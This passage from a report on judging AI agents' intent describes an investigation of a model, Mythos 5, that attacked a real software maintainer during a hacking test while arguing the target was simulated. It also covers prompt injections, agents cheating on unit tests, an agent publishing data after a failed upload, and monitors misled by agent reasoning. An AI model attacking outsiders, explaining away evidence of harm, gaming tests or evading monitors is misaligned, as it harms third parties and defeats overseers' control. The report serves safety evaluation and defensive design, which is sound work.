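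In August, AISI said it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent's written reasoning was inconsistent on this point. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent thought it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real" (GitHub hosts the project), but the agent went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise.

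The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. Those conditions explain how the agents could attack outsiders. But AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the other 112 runs, so the conditions don't explain why some agents attacked outsiders and most didn't.

### Why investigators replayed the run

In July, Anthropic disclosed three other incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. It said the models appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims based solely on what the models had said. By then, it had replayed the runs and shown the model different evidence.

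In two of those cases, replays added to what the transcript showed. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When investigators replayed the case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it had probably attacked partly because it wrongly believed it was authorised. In the other case, an unreleased research model had stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the systems were real. In most replays it carried on, so it may have stopped the first time by luck rather than restraint.

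*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI did the same for the attack on the software project. During a long run, the software running the agent periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. AISI produced a summary at the point where the agent was about to submit the malicious change and edited it. They then either let a model continue the task for up to 50 turns or asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator made up the results of the tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

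The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

The clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said about the attack but not whether it attacked. On average, it took about four clarifications before the model, when asked, was more likely than not to say that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, which makes a true rate below about 89% unlikely.

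The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack. It continued in 3 of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise those three, and an agent that sometimes ignores a direct prohibition is a problem. The other 22 are at least as informative about motive, because they show that Mythos 5 usually obeyed an order to stop, while 16 facts that should have led it to stop had no visible effect.

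### A different model in the same place

Anthropic also replayed the AISI run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript. Under similar conditions, three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays.

AISI's clarifications changed what the same model was told, to test whether a belief about the maintainer was driving the attack. Anthropic's comparison instead put different models in the same situation, to test whether the situation alone was enough to produce an attack. The other models rarely or never attacked, so much of the explanation must lie in Mythos 5.

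The 83% and AISI's 25 out of 25 aren't directly comparable. AISI counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, and its replays started when the agent was about to submit the code. Both figures also describe an agent that had already come a long way towards the attack. The chance that a complete run includes one is

**P(attack) = P(reaching that point) × P(attack | reaching that point)**

Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in one of its 43 original runs, or about 2%. Replaying a run from a late point shows how firmly an agent holds to a plan, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would adopt that plan.

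To see how often models get there, Järviniemi and colleagues invented 100 other hacking exercises, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. Everything the agents could reach was simulated. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main kind of reason in its written reasoning when it stopped short:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
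|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 seems to have held back mainly because it expected the attack to fail. An auditor who counted only completed attacks would have treated the two as equally safe. The reasons are only indicative, since many runs contained a mixture of them. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

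### Three explanations for the attack

Mythos 5 went on attacking in situations where it could say, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. This is evidence against the explanation that it sincerely but wrongly believed the maintainer was simulated. Such a mistake would be understandable, since most of what an agent meets in a practice exercise is simulated. But if that belief had caused the attack, telling the agent that the maintainer was real should have made it attack less often.

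This result weakens the explanation that Mythos 5 held a mistaken belief, but doesn't rule it out. The edited summary sometimes contradicted itself, and Mythos 5 noticed this in at least one replay. Mythos 5 may also have held one view while working and given another when asked. Even so, if 16 clarifications failed to change a mistaken belief, that failure would itself need explaining.

Another possibility is that the agent didn't much care whether it harmed anyone. Anthropic uses the term "recklessness" for a milder version of this, a willingness to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. Indifference to harm fits the replays well, because facts about the maintainer would make no difference to such an agent. It also fits what the models wrote, since only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to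 real people or systems.

However, Mythos 5 often argued that its target was simulated, which an indifferent agent would have had no reason to do. This suggests a third explanation, that the task biased its reasoning towards whatever conclusion would let it continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think it likely.

They base this on the quality of the models' arguments. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification. The most common was that a file of instructions for Claude in the project was a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use Claude often have such a file. Another was the circular argument that the maintainer must be part of the exercise, because the exercise must be solvable and no other way in had worked.

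Every observed invalid justification was for the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model compared, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. In replays with all 16 clarifications, it also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, though the evidence didn't support this.

The direction of the errors is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so every argument for a simulation had a false conclusion, which makes flaws more likely and easier to spot. A model trained on thousands of artificial exercises might also call everything simulated out of habit, whether or not this helped it.

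Reversing the incentive would show whether a model calls things simulations out of habit or because doing so helps it finish its task. In such a test, the agent could finish only if a real supervisor signed off, but the only account it could find would plainly be a simulation. A model acting out of habit should recognise the simulation, while one reasoning towards the task should find excuses to call the supervisor real.

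A similar doubt applies to one of Anthropic's findings about an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from that run without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to read the results as signs of a real system. The original agent's reading may have been biased, but it also had a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation, because a prompt that the copies did not see said there was no internet access.

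A mix of recklessness and distorted reasoning fits the evidence best, and Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the PyPI case. Under each explanation, the agent was trying to solve the exercise. It also intended, on the counterfactual definition of intent, to get its code into the project as a means to that aim. The explanations differ on how the agent handled the evidence that a real person was in the way.

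The answer affects which safeguards would work. An agent that is mistaken about its targets needs better information, but one that explains away the evidence can also mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. When Anthropic tested such monitors on its earlier incidents, they missed the PyPI attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

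### What replay cannot settle

Replays are themselves simulations, so an agent in a replay is correct to call its target simulated. Most of the models described the internet services they reached as real more often than as simulated. GPT-6 Astra was an exception, and stated in 89% of its runs in the invented exercises that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

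A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs in the invented exercises. Newer Anthropic models considered it far more often and attacked far less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. AISI says it can't confidently credit training while awareness has risen so much. Another replay would help only if the model didn't recognise it as a test.

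The gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether continuing would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often said yes and attacked anyway. Only three showed a clear gap when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. Answers can also depend on the audience, as in Anthropic's earlier investigation, where Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

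A direct question about harm may make a model consider harm when it had not done so while working. Mythos 5 could therefore have known that the attack was harmful and gone ahead anyway, or it could have had that knowledge available and never used it. In either case, it would answer the question correctly and still attack in the replay.

Replay also can't show how the model came to be this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic, which had access, found no single root cause. Some of its training runs contained biased reasoning, but the rate of such reasoning didn't rise as training went on.

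All these experiments involve hacking exercises, so they don't show whether Mythos 5 would also dismiss evidence that its environment is real during routine work, such as filing expenses. But models can wrongly suspect a simulation in ordinary work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that its models showed this suspicion in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says the environment isn't real.

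## How do the three approaches compare, and what do they add together?

Most companies collect less evidence than AISI's investigators had, so they have to decide which kinds are worth the cost.

| | Prompt analysis | Trace analysis | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is observed | Text that reaches the model | Tool calls, system calls and their effects | A hash of code, instructions or settings, and the signer's key |
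| When it is available | Before the agent acts, though more text arrives during the run | As the agent proposes each action, or afterwards | Before the run, and at each later check |
| Who could falsify it | A user who lies, or anyone who writes something the agent reads | The agent, if it can edit the log, or whoever controls the machine | A thief with the signing key, or whoever controls the machine that computes the hash |
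| Main cause of false alarms | Legitimate text that resembles an attack | Unusual but legitimate tasks | Harmless updates |
| Cost | Almost nothing for rules and probes, but up to double the running cost for a capable judge | A few percent of speed for recording, plus storage and any judge | Milliseconds for an ordinary signature, but over half a minute per turn for some proofs |
| Privacy | Exposes whatever the user writes | Can expose documents and personal data | Exposes little content, but can tie actions to a person |

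For questions about intent, the most important difference between the three approaches is who could falsify the evidence. The people an analyst has most reason to suspect often write the prompts themselves. They would have to break into the service that received a call to falsify its log, and they would need the signing key to forge a signature. But the evidence that is hardest to forge is also the least informative about what an agent is trying to do.

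### Six uploads with different causes

Suppose that the reporting agent sends the customer table outside the company on six occasions, each for a different reason. The table shows what each approach would probably find:

| Case | Prompt analysis | Trace analysis | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request: an employee asks for the table so that he can sell it | Detects it | Shows the upload but not the reason | Passes |
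| Disguised request: he says the address belongs to an auditor | Probably misses it | Shows an unfamiliar address | Passes |
| Redirected agent: a web page contains hidden instructions to upload the table | Detects it if the detector recognises the text | Shows the page, then the upload | Passes |
| Swapped code: an attacker has changed a tool so that it secretly sends a copy | Misses it | Shows it only in system calls or network records | Fails, if the signature covers the tool's code |
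| Harmful means: a delivery fails, so an unaltered agent posts the table on a public site | Finds nothing wrong | Shows the failure and the workaround | Passes |
| Honest mistake: the agent confuses two clients with similar names | Shows which client the user meant | Shows the wrong address | Passes |

The open request is the easiest case for a prompt detector because the employee states his purpose. It is harder for a monitor that only checks whether actions match the user's request, because in this case they do match. *Ajar* (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode, which judges actions this way, and found that it allowed every call presented to it when the instruction came in the user's own message.

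If the employee claims to be working with an auditor, nothing in the text or the log shows that he is lying. Someone would have to contact the auditor, or the company would need a list of approved addresses. A signed request would at least show afterwards which employee had made it.

When a web page redirects the agent, the prompt and the trace support each other. Hidden text on the page shows that someone tried to redirect the agent, and an upload to the address in that text is strong evidence that the attempt succeeded. The signature check still passes because it covers only the approved configuration, which doesn't include the page.

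Swapped code is the only case a signature check can settle, and only if the signature covers that code. Agentic JWT's default checksum leaves out the code behind each tool, so it would still match after a swap. The prompt and the model's tool call would also look normal.

The harmful workaround resembles an incident that Anthropic describes. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. Nobody had asked Claude to publish the report there, and there is no sign that anyone had altered the agent, so the order of events is the best evidence of why it tried. The AISI attack also belongs in this row.

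Investigators can detect the honest mistake only by comparing the prompt, which names one client, with the trace, which shows another client's address. But an agent that deliberately chose the wrong client would leave the same mismatch. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to examine the agent's other runs or replay the task with less similar names.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection, or a goal of the model's own. Auto mode blocks the action in all four cases. Blocking is enough to keep the customer table inside the company, but it isn't enough to decide what to repair.

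### Making the agent declare its reasons

A trace doesn't include the agent's reasons, so some developers have started requiring agents to state them. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that can't run a shell command without declaring its type and giving a reason of at least 20 characters. Three of the seven types are read-only (collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work), and the other four cover setup, lasting changes, reverting a change and cleaning up. The software compares the files before and after each command. If a command declared as read-only has changed a file, it records a contradiction in a journal that the agent can't edit.

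The experiment used programming tasks whose unit tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Two open models completed 400 runs and cheated in 49, either by changing the tests or by tailoring their code to them. Human raters judged that the agent's declared reasons revealed the cheating in 44 of the 49. In one case, the agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of expected values to pass the tests.

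Comparing declarations with effects added almost nothing to this result. It found contradictions in only 3 runs, and the declared reasons had already exposed all 3. In the 33 runs where agents tailored their code, they used file-editing tools. The software assigns the type for those tools itself, so there was no declaration to compare with the effects.

The miss rate was therefore about 10%, but Bobadilla and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate. The raters looked only at runs that involved cheating, and at the calls that carried it out. An auditor who didn't know which runs and calls those were would have to search about 7,000 calls. The agents in this test also faced no consequences for what they wrote in the journal. A model that learned in training that candid reasons lead to blocked commands might give less candid ones.

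### Taking the tools away from the planner

*Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removes the planning model's access to tools. For each step, the planner submits a contract containing a goal of up to 100 words, an exact quotation from the user, and limits such as which folders the step may write to. Ordinary code checks that the user wrote the quoted words. A smaller, trusted model then decides how much of the goal the user authorised and writes the tool call.

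They compared this with two kinds of review, in which the small model could only approve or refuse a command the planner had written. In a blind review, it received the user's messages and the command. In an informed review, it also received the planner's goal and the quotation. The 96 test requests involved cancelling jobs, restarting services or deleting stored files, often with ambiguous targets.

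With the original wording, agents changed something they weren't authorised to change in 10 runs with contracts, 10 with blind review, 2 with informed review and 15 with no check. Many runs stopped because the requests contained an unexplained term, so Wang and colleagues explained it and repeated the test:

| Setup | Finished safely | Changed something unauthorised | Left work unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
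| Planner alone | 21 | 14 | 61 |
| Blind review | 32 | 25 | 39 |
| Informed review | 19 | 18 | 59 |
| Contracts | 35 | 29 | 32 |

Contracts led to the most completed work and the most unauthorised changes. The setups differed mainly in how often the agent acted. In each setup, the agent made an unauthorised change in between 40% and 49% of the runs where it changed anything.

All of these errors came from requests that covered a range of items, such as the user's old jobs within a series of tickets. The small model could not check which jobs belonged to the user because it had no access to the computer system. The planner could therefore name the wrong jobs, quote the user accurately and get the step approved. Telling the small model to decline when unsure made no difference, since nothing in the contract suggested that the jobs were wrong.

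Contracts did leave a clear record. All 181 objects that changed under them appeared by name in the contract for that step, so an auditor who could look up the owners would know exactly what to check. Contracts also helped when the planner added unrequested work. The small model could carry out just the authorised part, and it completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs, compared with 16 of 30 for informed review. Contracts were slower, with a median run of 210 seconds against 25 for the planner alone. Wang and colleagues used cooperative models, so they don't know how well contracts would work against a planner that tries to deceive.

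### Tying signed permission to a text of intent

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, combines signatures with prompt and trace checks for chains of agents that pass tasks to one another. Each agent gets a token containing its permissions, a description of its task and the hash of the previous token. A central service authenticates the tokens with a secret key and makes three checks:

- Before it issues a token, it compares the task description with the user's original goal, using a list of suspicious words and a small language model.
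- When the agent makes a call, it blocks anything missing from the token's list of permitted calls.
- When the call returns, it blocks any type of output missing from a list of permitted types.

On 516 artificial scenarios, the system caught all 150 attacks and raised no alarms in the 366 harmless cases, but the two lists did equally well without the intent check. Patil gives conflicting figures for how well that check does alone. In one table, the version with extra training catches 88.3% of attacks, but in the text, the intent check catches only 20 of the 150, or 13%. The higher figure matches the result of a separate test on the 190 examples used for the extra training. The check also caught about 13% of attacks when attackers carefully paraphrased their aims.

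Patil built both the system and the benchmark, and designed each type of attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the software works as designed, but little evidence of how it would handle attacks that someone else might invent. Patil acknowledges that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, produced a permitted type of output and came with an innocent description.

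*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a similar combination of signed receipts for actions, a written specification of the agent's goals and limits, and small models that compare the two. The results from 150 test runs are hard to use because the false alarm rate is below 7% in the text but 9% in a table, and Gupta doesn't report how many violations the models missed.

### Judging actions against the user's request

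Auto mode, which many people already use, combines prompt and trace analysis. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might bias the classifier toward approval, and the results of tool calls, which might contain injected text.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of evidence. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Including the user's request therefore improved its judgement of the trace, but also adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at recognising overeager actions.

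The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower review of the flagged actions cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4%. The review also lets some dangerous actions through, raising the miss rate on Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. On 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, the full system missed 5.7%.

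Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside its project without review by the classifier, because developers can inspect and undo such edits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the vague-instruction test that BestHub summarised. In that test, 36.8% of the 253 actions bypassed the classifier this way, which explains only part of the 81% miss rate. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 31.9% of the others.

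Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the share of artificial attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

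### When does a second check help?

As with false alarms, a second check reduces misses a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. In that case,

**P(both miss) = m₁ × m₂**

where m₁ and m₂ are the two checks' miss rates. Suppose that a prompt detector and a model that judges traces each miss 20% of harmful runs. Out of 1,000 harmful runs, each would miss 200, but both would miss only 40.

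Now suppose that 150 of the 1,000 runs contain an injected text that gets past the detector, redirects the agent and then misleads the judge, which reads the same text in the transcript. Each check still misses 200 runs, so its miss rate when tested alone is still 20%. Each check's other 50 misses fall among the remaining 850 runs, and by chance they overlap in about 3. Together, the checks miss about 153 runs instead of 40. If the shared text caused all 200 misses, the second check would catch no additional runs.

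Errors can also overlap without a shared attack. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Eckhardt and Lee's result that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently developed programs fail together. For example, if each check misses 36% of the harder half of the runs and 4% of the easier half, each still misses 200, but about 66 runs get past both. A second judge from another vendor may not help much, because the same paper found correlated errors between judges from different vendors. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that three judges reading the same document amount to one monitor.

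In Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human reviewers, 1,053 paid testers in a coding study each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, compared with the roughly 16 expected if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Using both would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. People may be more careful with their own projects than in a paid study, but they approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in ordinary use.

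A second check with the power to veto actions can also block legitimate work. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reviewers 1,215 requests to judge under formal access rules. One model wrongly approved just 1 of the 448 forbidden requests and correctly approved 757 of the 767 legitimate ones. Adding a second reviewer removed the one wrong approval but cut correct approvals from 757 to 586.

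Overlap in false alarms is helpful, because two checks that wrongly stop the same task do less damage than two that wrongly stop different ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied seven defences against jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. In separate tests, at least one defence refused 60% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with the 81% expected if their errors had been independent. But when the seven ran together, they affected one another and the refusal rate was 83%, so separate test results may not predict how a combined system behaves.

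Checks that use different evidence are more likely to make different errors. In August 2026, Willison described an attack that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. A software package tells the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. The request and the command both look ordinary. A log of system calls could show the theft, and a rule that allows only signed, approved programs could prevent it. But both can fail together, because someone who controls the machine may be able to edit the log and report an old checksum.

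### Should a monitor infer intent or enforce limits?

Some researchers conclude that monitors should work out what the user wanted and judge the agent against it. Others would rather check actions and outputs against stated limits, without considering intent.

One reason to infer intent is that the same action can be right for one user and wrong for another. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) notes that deleting database records looks dangerous but is correct if the user asked the agent to clean up test data. Conversely, calls that are each permitted can together leak data, as with the reporting agent. Errico would still ban some actions outright, such as deleting a production database. For most others, a limit strict enough to prevent every misuse would also prevent legitimate work.

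Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, add that developers can't tell whether a collection of limits is complete without defining what it would mean for an agent to carry out the user's intent. They describe an agent that reviews a scientific paper. The paper's text says that leading experts consider it the best work in its field, and the agent gives it a higher score. The agent has made no forbidden call and received no instruction, but the user hasn't got the honest review they wanted. Part of the proposed definition rules this out:

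**J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)**

Here J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, d is the document, and δ is added text that shouldn't affect the correct answer. Engineers can test this by replaying the decision without the praise and checking whether the score changes. Checking the agent's calls against a list of permitted ones would never reveal the problem.

In *You Can't Verify Intent. Can You Verify Output?*, Maine argues that nobody can verify an autonomous agent's intent, because it depends on everything the agent has read and changes as the agent works. The agent's outputs are definite, so a company can sign their exact bytes. Maine concedes that signatures wouldn't expose a harmful plan made up of legitimate-looking steps. Signing a bad output also doesn't prevent it, so the argument for limits is stronger when software checks each action before it takes effect.

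A check against a fixed limit doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, so an attacker can't change the result by persuasion, and an auditor can repeat the check later and get the same answer. Inferring intent from text guarantees neither. In Patil's example, an agent is assigned to summarise patterns in denied benefit claims. An agency could use the summary to check the quality of its decisions or to find ways of denying more claims, and the wording of the assignment would be the same. Willison responded to auto mode's results by looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would remove the need to judge what the agents intend to do with them.

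The two positions can be combined in practice. *Permission isn't purpose*, a post by Sinha and Zaharia for the data company Databricks, describes an agent that checks the quality of customer data. The agent can also give people access to the data, because its other jobs require it. An attacker puts a fake audit notice in a customer record, telling the agent to give an outsider access, and the agent complies. In a second run, a person first approves a set of rules based on the session's declared purpose. The rules let the agent read the table, require it to ask before posting to a dashboard and forbid it to grant access, so the attack fails.

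The software in this demonstration uses the task's purpose only to write rules limiting the agent, before the agent has read anything hostile. After that, the software doesn't have to infer anything. Sinha and Zaharia chose the attack themselves, and they note that the rules control which actions run but not what data passes through the permitted ones.

How far a company can rely on inference probably depends on how much the user has said. When Jing and colleagues gave models a written policy and evidence of who had authorised what, two of the eight setups judged all 160 cases correctly, though others made many mistakes. In the contract experiment, where requests didn't identify the exact items, nearly half of the runs that changed anything went wrong. These tests used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that models are better at applying a stated permission than at guessing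 an unstated one. When the evidence is insufficient, Errico recommends suspending the action until someone supplies more, which would have been sensible for many of the contract requests.

Ruth's hotel bill is difficult for both software limits and a judge. Software that enforced her $200 limit on each line would have accepted the $190 for the room and the $70 for "conference facilities". A judge that had her message and the invoice might have noticed that the hotel had charged $260 for one night, or might have accepted the agent's description. A rule that every line must match the invoice would have caught the false entry reliably, but someone would have had to think of it before the agent filed the claim.
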